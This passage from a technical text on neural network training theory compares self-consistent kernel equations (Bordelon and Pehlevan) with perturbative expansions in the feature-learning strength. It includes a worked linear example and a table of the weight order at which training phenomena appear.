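For one hidden layer and one training example of unit length, let h be the input to a typical unit and z its outer weight. Both start as independent standard Gaussian numbers and then change according to

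dh/dt = −γ₀ r z σ′(h)

dz/dt = −γ₀ r σ(h)

The kernel is an average over units, K = ⟨σ(h)²⟩ + ⟨z²σ′(h)²⟩, and the residual follows dr/dt = −Kr. The residual in turn drives the units, so all the equations have to be solved together.

Describing deeper networks requires separate kernels for the activations and gradients of each layer, at every pair of training times. Bordelon and Pehlevan start from a guess for these kernels, sample many units from the distribution that the guess implies, average over the samples to get new kernels, and repeat until the kernels stop changing. This procedure does not assume that the features change only slightly.

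With a linear activation, the equations have an exact solution. If the output starts at zero and ends at the target y, the kernel rises from 2 to

K_end = 2√(1 + γ₀²y²)

Expanding this in powers of γ₀ gives 2 + γ₀²y² − ¼γ₀⁴y⁴ + …, which converges only when |γ₀y| ≤ 1.

| γ₀y | Exact kernel | First correction only | First two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 2.25 | 2.23 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 2.75 |
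| 2 | 4.47 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6.32 | 11.00 | −9.25 |

The last entry is impossible, since a kernel of an input with itself cannot be negative. As in the earlier one-weight example, the failure comes from assuming that the features change little. A missing cubic term cannot be the cause, because this network is an exact quadratic model. Under the tangent-kernel scaling, a network of width m corresponds to γ₀ = 1/√m, so the series in γ₀² becomes a series in 1/m.

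Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same weakness in nonlinear networks. They compared their self-consistent solution with a constant kernel, the leading correction to that kernel, and a theory that treats forward and backward signals as independent. Each approximation became inaccurate in some settings where the self-consistent solution remained accurate. They also trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR images and found that the loss and the kernels evolved similarly when γ₀ was the same.

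Expansions still give explicit formulas that show how depth, activation and starting weights affect the kernel, and they cover the differences between random starts, which disappear at infinite width. The self-consistent equations usually have to be solved numerically, and they assume that the number of examples and the training time stay fixed as the width grows. Solving them also takes a lot of computation, because with 100 examples and 100 time points, each kernel is a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns. An expansion works better when features change by a few per cent, and the self-consistent equations work better when the kernel changes by a large factor.

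### The lowest order for each phenomenon

The table lists the lowest order in the weights at which a model reproduces each phenomenon in this and earlier sections. "Calculated" means that a derivation exists but is not fully rigorous.

| Phenomenon | Lowest order | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training at infinite width under the tangent-kernel scaling | Linear | Proved |
| Any change in the tangent kernel | Quadratic | Proved |
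| Catapults | Quadratic | Proved in special cases, measured in networks |
| Learning low-rank targets from less data than a fixed kernel needs | Quadratic | Proved for some targets and training methods |
| Escape from near-zero weights | Quadratic if two layers start small, order r if r layers do | Calculated for smooth networks |
| First effect of query and key weights in an attention head with all weights near zero | Quartic | Proved |
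| Curvature that settles near 2/η | Quadratic | Proved for two weights, measured in random models |
| Size and period of oscillations at the edge of stability | At least cubic in the network tested | Measured, exact order unknown |
| Rise in curvature, expanding around the initial weights | Above quadratic in the network tested | Measured, exact order unknown |
| Kernel changes of order 1/width in deep smooth networks | Cubic in general, quadratic if linear | Calculated, with sizes proved by Huang and Yau |
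| Kernel changes of order 1/width² | Fifth in general | Conjectured |
| Accuracy of ordinary image classifiers, expanding around the initial weights | Above quartic in the networks tested | Measured, exact order unknown |
| Finite feature changes at infinite width | No fixed order in general | Calculated; Yang and Hu proved that no higher-order kernel equation is a limit |
| ReLU units switching on or off | No order | Proved |
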